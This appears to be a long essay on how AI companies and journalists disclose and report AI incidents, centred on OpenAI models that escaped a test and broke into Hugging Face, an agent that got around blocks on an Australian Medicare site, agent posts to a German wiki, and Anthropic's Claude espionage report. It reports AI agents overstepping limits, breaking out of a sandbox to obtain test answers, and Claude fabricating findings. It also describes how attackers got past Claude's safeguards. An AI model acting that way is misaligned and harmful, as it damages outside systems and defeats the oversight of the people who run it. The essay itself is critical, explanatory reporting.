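OpenAI's models carried out the intrusion between July 9 and July 13. On July 16, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent system running on an unknown model. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement and was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data.

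This was a good first notice with one flaw. Hugging Face wrote that it didn't know whether the attacker had used a "jailbroken" commercial model (one tricked into ignoring its safeguards) or an unrestricted open model. Both explanations implied that someone had intended an attack, and both were wrong. A list of possible explanations can mislead readers as much as a single guess if it omits the right one.

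On July 17, OpenAI didn't know whether its models were responsible either. According to its later technical report, the company contacted Hugging Face that day as a customer, to find out whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. If a reporter had asked then whether its models were responsible, OpenAI could have sincerely and confidently said no, and been wrong.

On July 19 a security alert led OpenAI's staff to unusual activity in their research systems. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the models had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the attack. OpenAI told the public quickly, on July 21, a day after it made the connection. But it had been slow to notice the activity, since the models had by then been out of bounds for well over a week.

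In its July 21 statement, OpenAI (2026) called its findings "preliminary" and promised more when its investigation was complete, but gave no date. At a press event two days later, its president, Greg Brockman, avoided questions about the incident. More details came from Hugging Face, which published a detailed timeline on July 27, and from Reuters, which reported on July 28 that the models had also reached systems at Modal, a cloud computing company. OpenAI added seven bullet points to its original post the same day (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

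On August 6, OpenAI disclosed that agents had compromised its own systems shortly before attacking Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). The full technical report came out on August 26, with a summary in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

#### What changed between versions

| Subject | Early account | Later account |
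|---|---|---|
| Models | "A combination" that included GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model" (July 21) | The second model was an internal prototype never meant for release (July 28); two models took part, and the prototype did most of it (August 26) |
| Other services | OpenAI mentioned only Hugging Face (July 21) | The models had used four accounts on four other services (July 28) |
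| Modal | The models had reached Modal's systems (July 28) | They had broken into one customer's application, and Modal's own platform was secure (July 29) |
| Discovery | OpenAI's security team found the activity "internally" (July 21) | The alert came on July 19, three days after Hugging Face went public (August 26) |
| Earlier warnings | None mentioned (July 21) | Staff had seen related activity in May and June (August 26) |
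| Monitoring | OpenAI had turned off some safeguards on purpose (July 21) | A monitoring system that would probably have caught the models was not running on these tests (August 26) |

Some of these changes were clarifications. Modal explained that the application belonged to a customer, who had left it open to anyone on the internet, and that Modal's "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way". It was therefore wrong to say that Modal was hacked, though a customer's application running on it had been. Hugging Face also made corrections, which *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* lists by date. The campaign had lasted about four and a half days, but the intruders had spent only about two and a half of those inside Hugging Face.

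The phrase "pre-release model" caused avoidable confusion because it suggested a product on its way to customers. The number of models was also unclear. On July 21, *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reported that there were two. Brockman then told Fortune that OpenAI had named two but had only used the phrase "a combination". Two turned out to be the correct number for the Hugging Face intrusion, but a third model gained access to OpenAI's own systems on July 19.

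The sentence about discovery is more troubling because it was literally true. OpenAI's staff had found unusual activity on their own systems. Kahn and Forlini understandably reported that OpenAI had detected the attack on Hugging Face and contacted the company. Readers would not have guessed that Hugging Face had gone public three days before OpenAI's alert. Like the overstated claims of originality in OpenAI's mathematics announcements, the wording happened to flatter OpenAI.

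The largest change was about earlier warnings. In late May a team at OpenAI had seen an agent using the internet when it shouldn't have been able to. On June 27 staff traced another alert to the same kind of cybersecurity test and advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI maintains that the leaders who handled a further incident in early July did not understand what the agents were doing. Redwood Research reviewed the models' behaviour with METR but did not examine OpenAI's investigation, so nobody independent has confirmed that claim.

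Still, nothing published later overturned the central claim of July 21, that OpenAI's models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face to get the test's answers. If OpenAI had waited for the full report, security teams would have spent another 36 days looking for a criminal who didn't exist. One case can't settle the dispute, but here OpenAI lost little accuracy by speaking early. Most of the damage came from what it left out and from not saying when it would give the next update.

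### The Medicare breach and the German wiki

In June, before the Hugging Face intrusion, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's researchers had asked the agent to look into public spending on medicine. When the site blocked its requests, the agent got around the blocks and read files that were not public. Investigators have found no evidence that the agent saw anyone's personal information.

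The Australian public heard about this 97 days later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed the delay from emails and text messages tabled in parliament:

| Stage | Dates in 2026 (Australian time) | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Breach until OpenAI recorded it | June 19 to August 12 at the latest | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI's record until its email to the government | August 12 to September 10 | At least 29 days |
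| Email until public announcement | September 10 to September 24 | 14 days |

According to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026), OpenAI says it learned of the Medicare breach only in August, while reviewing misaligned behaviour by its models. That explains why it didn't disclose the breach earlier, but not why it waited after finding out. When OpenAI published its long account of the Hugging Face intrusion, it had known about the Medicare breach for at least two weeks and had not told the Australian government.

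The email went to a mailbox where the public reports security flaws. OpenAI called it a notice about a "security vulnerability" and said one of its models had "identified a way" to make the server carry out instructions. Further down, the details showed that the model had used the flaw, but someone skimming the inbox could easily have taken the email for a helpful tip. Nobody at the agency noticed it for almost 36 hours, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. A better first line would have been "Our AI agent entered your system without permission on June 19".

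In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), Anthony Albanese objected to how late the notification came and how it was made. A journalist there reasonably asked how long the government itself had taken to find the email. The tabled messages also show that officials worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. Organisations that share an incident often face this problem, and they can reduce it by agreeing on a publication time as soon as they are in contact.

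OpenAI was also slow to disclose that its agents had written to outside websites, including a dormant German wiki for software developers. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts there and published a report on September 4. The next day, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. Company officials had known for weeks but kept quiet while they dealt with Hugging Face, according to a Reuters report cited in Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. OpenAI defended itself by saying that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour.

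OpenAI went public one day after linking its models to a break-in that the victim had already announced. It took at least 29 days to tell the Australian government about another that nobody outside the company had noticed, and it acknowledged the wiki episode only after others had published it. The comparison isn't exact, because the Hugging Face intrusion was more serious and OpenAI was searching through billions of test and training runs in August. Still, outside pressure seems to have affected the timing more than the facts did.

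### Reporting duties in California, New York and the EU

Laws can supply some of that pressure. The main duties for companies with the most advanced models were as follows in December 2026:

| Place | Status | Deadline for a report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) | In force since January 1, 2026 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, a suitable authority such as the police |
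| New York (RAISE Act) | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | 72 hours after the company determines that an incident occurred | State government |
| European Union (AI Act, Article 55) | Duty since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

The EU also has a voluntary code of practice, signed by OpenAI, that sets deadlines. Companies should send a first report within two days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Fortune (2026), in its September report on the wiki, attributes limits of two and 15 days to Article 55, which sets no number of days.

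Fortune also wrote that no US legislation required OpenAI to disclose such incidents, which is close to true but too broad. California's law mostly covers incidents that kill or injure people, which neither the Hugging Face intrusion nor the wiki episode did. But it also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI designed its test to provoke hacking, but not an escape, so lawyers could argue about whether the law covered the intrusion.

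These rules may change. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and Australia's government plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

#### Why a report to a regulator does not inform the public

A company can meet all these deadlines without the public learning anything. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law, and its emergency office will publish only an anonymized yearly summary, starting in 2027. The European Commission confirmed receiving a report from OpenAI about the German wiki but would not say when. After the Hugging Face intrusion, The National (2026) asked the FBI whether OpenAI had told federal authorities, and the FBI declined to comment.

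There are sensible reasons for this secrecy. Companies may report more fully if they know that competitors and attackers won't read the report, and officials may need technical details that would be dangerous to publish. But someone who hears that a company "has reported the incident to the authorities" learns nothing about what happened.

The 15-day reporting limit is also far too long for the first hours of a viral AI incident, and it starts when the company discovers the incident or decides that it counts as one. In the Medicare case, a 15-day limit from discovery would have required a report by August 27 at the latest, two weeks before OpenAI's email but still more than two months after the breach. Companies therefore need a separate plan for what they will tell the public, and publishing a statement doesn't fulfill the legal duty to report.

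### A model first statement

A first statement should cover what happened, how the company knows, what it doesn't know, what people did, which safeguards were on, what would change the account, and when the next update will come. OpenAI could have published this on July 21:

> At least two OpenAI models escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, the intrusion that Hugging Face disclosed on July 16. We learned of it after Hugging Face's announcement. On July 19 a security alert led us to unusual activity in our research systems, and on July 20 we found Hugging Face credentials in files that the models had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced some of those credentials in response to the attack. We do not yet know whether other models took part, how many other services they used, or everything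 they took. We are also checking whether we missed earlier warnings, and Hugging Face is assessing the effect on its customers and partners. Our staff designed the test and instructed the models to find and exploit security flaws within it. We have seen no sign that anyone told them to attack Hugging Face. They appear to have been looking for the test's answers. The test restricted the models' internet access, but we had deliberately turned off filters that block dangerous cyber activity and made the models less likely to refuse it. We have stopped the test. We will revise this account if we find that other models took part, that the models entered other systems, or that a person directed the attack. We will date every change and keep the earlier wording visible. We will post another update by 18:00 UTC on Thursday, July 23, even if we have nothing new to report.

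By July 21 OpenAI had the evidence for all of this except the time of the next update, which the company would have had to promise and then meet. The statement mentions the outside service, which the public didn't hear about until a week later. It leaves out the service's name, because the company that runs it might not yet have known, and the flaw, because attackers might have used it.

It also avoids the word "autonomous", which some readers will understand as "a machine with its own plans" and others as "a program running unattended". It is more informative to say that the models took many steps that nobody approved, but that people chose the goal, the tools and the safeguards.

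OpenAI's statement called the incident "unprecedented", referred to "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", and encouraged security teams to apply for access to its models. Both descriptions may well be accurate, but they are capability claims, which need more evidence than a company has on the first day. The invitation to apply also strengthened suspicions that the disclosure was an advertisement. OpenAI could have made it in a separate post a week later.

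Often a company will know much less than OpenAI did, for example when a screenshot of its chatbot threatening someone spreads overnight. It can still use a shorter version:

> We have seen the screenshot but do not know whether our model wrote the text. We have asked the person who posted it for a link to the full conversation, and we are searching our records. We will report what we find by noon tomorrow.

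In the first hours, an AI company has better options than saying "our model would never do this", which it can't know, or staying silent, which leaves other people to explain the screenshot.

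## What journalists can report in the first hours

A journalist can report a dramatic claim about AI immediately, as a claim, wait until somebody has checked it, or decide not to report it. Journalists usually have less evidence than the company involved, and they know that a rival may publish first.

### Report, wait or leave it alone

The best-known case for restraint comes from research on a different subject. In *The Oxygen of Amplification*, Phillips (2018) studied how journalists covered far-right manipulators during the 2016 US election, and argued that even critical stories could give the manipulators the audience they wanted. According to Columbia Journalism Review, one test Phillips suggests is whether a story has reached a "tipping point", meaning that people outside the online community where it began are sharing it. If it hasn't, an article will almost certainly push it past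 that point.

By this test, a newspaper should ignore an anonymous screenshot of a threatening chatbot seen by a few hundred people on one forum. Moltbook had passed the tipping point by the time Elon Musk posted about it. But the test becomes circular if newsrooms treat one another's articles as proof that a story has spread, because they are then copying one another, like people in an information cascade.

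The usual argument against waiting to publish is that other people will tell the story instead. Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd (2018) use the term "data void" for a search term that returns few reliable results, and warn that manipulators can exploit such gaps when news breaks. If careful reporters have written nothing about an AI incident by its first evening, someone who looks it up may instead read a thread by someone selling a product.

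Phillips's advice suits claims of unknown origin that readers can't act on, but it is less suited to a serious claim from a named source. Readers lost little by not hearing from people who wanted attention for its own sake, but they may need to know that an AI model broke into a company, even if the source also wants publicity.

Waiting makes sense when outsiders can check a claim quickly. A mathematician, for example, can often tell a reporter within hours whether a computer-checked proof matches the theorem a company has announced. But when only the company has the records, independent confirmation may take years.

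### How exaggeration gets into the news

*The association between exaggeration in health related science news* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases from leading British universities with the research behind them and with 668 news stories that followed. Much of the exaggeration in the news stories was already in the press releases.

| Type of exaggeration | Press releases that contained it | News stories that contained it when the release did | News stories that contained it when the release did not |
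|---|---|---|---|
| Advice that went beyond the study's | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Claims about cause that went beyond the study's | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animal results applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

If every press release had received equal coverage, about 39% of the stories would have exaggerated a causal claim. Roughly seven in ten of those would have been based on releases that also exaggerated, and journalists would have added the exaggeration in the rest. Sumner and colleagues found little evidence that exaggerated releases received more coverage.

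A comparison like this can't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration, since press officers and journalists may be tempted to exaggerate the same findings. Rachel Adams and colleagues (2019) therefore ran a randomised trial with 312 health press releases from nine press offices. They assigned some releases to include a plain statement about whether the study could show cause and effect. Such a statement appeared in 15% of the news stories about those releases and 10% of the stories about the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

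The press offices did not always follow the assignment, which made the comparison less clear. When releases were grouped by what they actually contained, the figures were 20% and 0%. This difference is larger but is weaker evidence, because the press offices had partly chosen which releases got a caveat. Releases assigned a caveat made the news about as often as the others (53% compared with 56%). So a press officer can add a caveat without losing coverage, but most reporters will leave it out.

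#### Company sources in AI coverage

Journalists who cover AI also depend heavily on announcements. Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* describes a 2018 analysis of eight months of articles from six British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new industry products, announcements or initiatives. The institute's later overview, *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, cites Canadian research that found "very few critical voices" in established media. Both findings predate most coverage of chatbots.

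More recent coverage is less flattering, at least in North America. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) found that North American news emphasized caution more than news elsewhere did, largely because its tone was more negative. But negative coverage isn't necessarily independent, because a company can supply the facts for an alarming story as easily as for an admiring one.

### Verbs that imply intention

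A reporter can also exaggerate with a single verb. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that even "say" can encourage readers to see the verb's subject as someone who means to speak. "Decided", "wanted" and "lied" suggest a mind even more strongly.

Studies differ on how often journalists write this way, mostly because they define it differently. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* reports that 45.5% of articles about language models presented the technology as an agent, something that acts, but only 8.8% of the articles in the study explicitly gave it a mental life. Jeanine Aune and colleagues (2025), who looked at mental verbs such as "learns", were surprised to find that news writers did not typically describe AI in human terms, according to News From The States. They found that even these verbs did not always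 treat AI as a person.

It is also unclear how much such wording affects readers. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave Americans articles about either language models or recommendation systems. One version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Among the 718 people who read these articles and passed a reading test, the wording made no substantial difference to opinions on losing control of AI, on jobs or on safety testing. A separate group of 97 read articles about catastrophic risks from AI, and their opinions did shift, so the survey could detect a change.

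Participants also ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by how responsible each was for a harm, and again the wording made little difference. That counts against Gebru and Bender's argument that phrases such as "rogue model" draw attention away from the company responsible. But Hou and colleagues tested neutral explanatory articles in a single sitting, so years of headlines about rogue models could still have an effect.

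Verbs such as "decided" can make a report about an incident false. "The AI decided to attack a bank" is a factual error if a person typed in the bank's name. A reporter can usually avoid the problem by stating who set the goal, what the software then did, and what people approved along the way.

### Anthropic's report of an AI-run spying campaign

Journalists faced all of these difficulties on November 13, 2025, when Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. Anthropic wrote that in mid-September it had detected hackers using Claude Code, a tool that lets its Claude model write and run programs. The hackers had targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and had broken into "a handful". Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese government sponsored the group.

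To get around Claude's safeguards, the hackers split the attack into tasks that looked harmless and pretended to be testing a client's defences. Anthropic estimated that AI had done 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It called the campaign "what we believe is the first documented case" of a large-scale cyberattack carried out with little human intervention.

#### The evidence Anthropic supplied

The report describes six phases of the attack and gives rough timings. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and writing code to exploit it, and a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the break-in. Anthropic also disclosed that Claude had often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, including login details that didn't work, so the hackers had to check its results.

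Anthropic did not name the victims or publish the attackers' prompts. It also left out indicators of compromise, which are traces such as the attackers' tools and the addresses of their computers. Investigators usually publish these so other organisations can check whether the same group has attacked them.

Anthropic also overstated some of its reasoning when it wrote that the speed of the operation "proves the use of an autonomous model". Several requests per second show that a program was sending them, since nobody can type that fast. But a program that sent a fixed series of requests would be just as fast, so speed alone can't show how many decisions people had made in advance.

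The figure of 80 to 90% is hard to interpret because Anthropic described it as a share of the "tactical" work in its full report but as a share of "the campaign" in a shorter summary on its website. Suppose people spent 200 hours building the system, then ten hours supervising while the AI did 90 hours of work. The AI would have done 90% of the work during the attack but only 30% overall. A reporter who prints the figure should state what it is a percentage of.

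The summary also misstated the peak speed as "thousands of requests per second", which Anthropic corrected the next day to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". The two rates differ by a factor of hundreds or more. The full report gives the lower rate, so a reporter could have caught the mistake by comparing the documents. Waiting a day would also have avoided it, and readers would have lost little because the attack was already two months old.

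#### What security researchers objected to

The lack of indicators drew the most criticism. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote on LinkedIn that the report contained nothing defenders could act on and that the techniques were "all off-the-shelf things", according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but wanted to know which tasks AI had really sped up and how often people had stepped in. Daniel Card, another researcher, called the whole thing a "marketing stunt", as heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reported.

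*Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* reports that other critics thought AI agents could not yet carry out multi-step tasks without human input and were little better than older hacking tools at automating attacks. It also reports that China's Foreign Ministry denied supporting hacking.

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, answered some of these points in an interview with CyberScoop. He said Anthropic had given the indicators privately to technology companies, research laboratories and others with which it had information-sharing agreements. He volunteered that building the system had been the hardest part and that people had done it. He estimated that the AI let one operator do what would have taken a team of about ten, but said "you still need a human operator".

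As evidence of a link to China, Klein cited overlaps with the computers and methods of known Chinese groups, the choice of targets, and activity that kept to office hours and paused for a Chinese holiday. Working hours are weak evidence, since many people share the time zone and a careful impostor could imitate them. The overlaps could be much stronger evidence, but outsiders couldn't examine them. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely watched American model, and suggested they might have wanted Anthropic to notice.

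#### What happened afterwards

On December 17, Logan Graham of Anthropic testified under oath to two subcommittees of the US House of Representatives. According to the transcript, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), he repeated the main claims and conceded that the campaign had used no fundamentally new techniques. The oath gave Anthropic a stronger reason to be accurate, but the evidence still came from one company.

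Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reported that every class of attacker the company had investigated was now working in a similar way. In one case, criminals took more than 2,100 sets of access tokens from a software provider in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. People still chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen. This time Anthropic did publish indicators for a Russian spying operation, and Microsoft had independently described part of that operation's method in July.

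The Hugging Face intrusion is better evidence that AI can carry out a complex break-in, because the victim reported it too. But it involved another company's newer models, so it can't confirm what Claude did in September 2025. No outside investigator appears to have publicly confirmed the 2025 campaign. Critics who thought AI agents couldn't carry out such attacks turned out to be wrong within a year, but the complaint that outsiders couldn't check Anthropic's account is still valid.

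#### How the headlines held up

Several publications dropped the qualifications. The day after the report came out, *Inside the First AI-Driven Cyber Espionage Campaign* (Underhill, 2025) included "what appears to be" in its first sentence but not in its headline. Digital Forensics Magazine's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* called the campaign the "First Fully Autonomous Cyber-Espionage Campaign" in its subtitle, though Anthropic had never claimed that. Two weeks later, Axios' *Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* (2025) described "the first documented case of an AI-orchestrated cyberattack" without attributing the description to Anthropic. The House Homeland Security Committee's announcement that day, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), used the more careful "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous" in its headline.

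Details also changed in the retelling. CyberScoop's otherwise careful article opened by saying the hackers used Claude to "breach at least 30 different organizations", but Anthropic had reported about 30 targets and only a handful of breaches. Lee's *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model* called them "30 US targets", although Graham's written testimony described foreign governments and global companies.

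Other headlines made it clear who was making the claim. The headline of Help Net Security's *Chinese cyber spies used Claude AI to automate 90% of their attack* ended with "Anthropic claims", though it gave only the top of Anthropic's range. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* also included the doubts, as did Murray (2025), *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, which continued "Experts have questions". Even this careful article, by a computer security researcher, said that Claude Code "frequently lied to the attackers". Anthropic had reported that the model produced false results, which it could have done without intending to deceive.

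### An order for checking a claim

Reporters can start with the checks that take an hour, then publish a story that attributes the claims to their source while they work on the slower checks. The espionage report, like OpenAI's mathematics announcements, made several claims at once, so reporters may need to repeat some checks for each claim.

| Check | What a reporter could learn about the espionage report | Time needed |
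|---|---|---|
| 1. Provenance: who made the claim, and how do they know? | Anthropic, from its own records of how the hackers used Claude | Up to an hour |
| 2. Exact wording: which qualifications does the original contain? | "Largely" without human intervention; about 30 targets and a handful of breaches | An hour |
| 3. Human involvement: what did people build, choose and approve? | They built the system, chose the targets and approved the main steps | An hour for the published account; a day or more for interviews |
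| 4. Number of attempts: how many failed? | Most of the 30; Anthropic did not publish how often individual steps failed | An hour to ask; days for an answer |
| 5. Replication: who could repeat or confirm the result? | Victims and organisations that had received the indicators | An hour to identify them; days or longer for results |
| 6. Independent expert: who outside the company has seen the evidence? | Possibly one of those organisations | Days |
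| 7. Disproof: what would show that the claim is false? | Logs showing that people gave most of the commands, or supposed victims finding no break-in | An hour to write down; months or years to settle |

The first thing to check is where the claim came from, because the rest of the story depends on the source being what it seems. For a screenshot, that may mean getting a link to the original conversation. For a dramatic story from a conference talk, it means calling the speaker, as the false report of a drone killing its operator showed.

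Reporters most often forget to ask how many attempts were made. If "a handful" means between three and six, the hackers succeeded against 10 to 20% of their targets. Anthropic didn't compare this with the success rate of ordinary hackers. Readers would judge the AI differently if they knew that ordinary hackers succeeded half as often, or twice as often.

Replication can mean repeating a capability or confirming an event, and the two are easy to confuse. CyberScoop notes that researchers at New York University had built a similar system earlier in 2025, which automated large parts of a ransomware attack. Their work made Anthropic's account more plausible, but it couldn't show that Chinese hackers had carried out the attack Anthropic described.

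The sixth check is harder than finding an expert to quote. Beaumont, Easterly and Murray gave useful assessments of a published document, but a reporter also needed someone who had seen what Anthropic left out of it. Once Klein said that other organisations had the indicators, the obvious next step was to ask Anthropic to name one willing to talk.

A reporter who writes down what would disprove a claim knows what to look for later and can also see when the claim is too vague to report as fact. "First documented case" is one example, because an earlier undocumented attack wouldn't disprove it.

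### An opening that would hold up either way

On the day of Anthropic's announcement, a newspaper could have published this:

> Anthropic says hackers used its AI to automate most of a spying campaign
>
> Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, said on Thursday that hackers had used Claude to try to break into about 30 companies and government agencies, and had succeeded in a few cases. The company believes the Chinese government sponsored them. It estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work during the attacks, using a system the hackers had built, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic has not named the victims or published technical evidence that would let others check its account, and we have not been able to confirm it. The company also promotes Claude as a tool for defending against such attacks.

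If a victim later published logs that supported Anthropic's estimate, every sentence in the newspaper's story would still be true. If the logs showed that people had done half the work, the newspaper could report that the estimate was too high without having to correct its story.

Readers may remember the spying and forget who reported it, so attribution protects the newspaper better than it protects them. For that reason, the fourth sentence of the story, where readers learn that the evidence is missing, should not be left to the bottom of the article. "Says" is a better word for the headline than "claims", which hints that the reporter has found a reason for doubt.

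### View counts and a quote from each side

A high view count may be a good reason to cover a story, since it suggests the story is past Phillips's tipping point, but it doesn't make the claim more likely to be true. It can also distort which stories editors choose. Phillips found that traffic figures had "tethered editorial strategy to analytics", in a passage quoted in Using Data's *The Tyranny of Analytics*. An editor who sees a post pass 50 million views learns that readers will click on an article about it, and may be tempted to treat that interest as verification of the claim.

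For almost any dramatic AI claim, a reporter can find one expert who is alarmed and another who thinks it is hype. Quoting both feels more like checking, but the reporter could find that pair whether the claim was true or false, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and readers have no reason to change their minds. If readers had seen Card's "marketing stunt" quote next to a warning from Anthropic, they would have learned only that people disagreed.

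Balanced coverage can also misrepresent what most experts think. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff (2004) studied articles on global warming in four leading American newspapers from 1988 to 2002. They found that about 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that people contributed to warming and the view that natural changes alone explained it, even though most climate scientists held the first view.

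Expert quotes are most useful when they are about evidence. Easterly asked which tasks AI had sped up and how often people had to step in, which gave readers a way to judge Anthropic's next statement. A reporter could have put the same questions to Klein and printed his answers, noting any questions he declined to answer.
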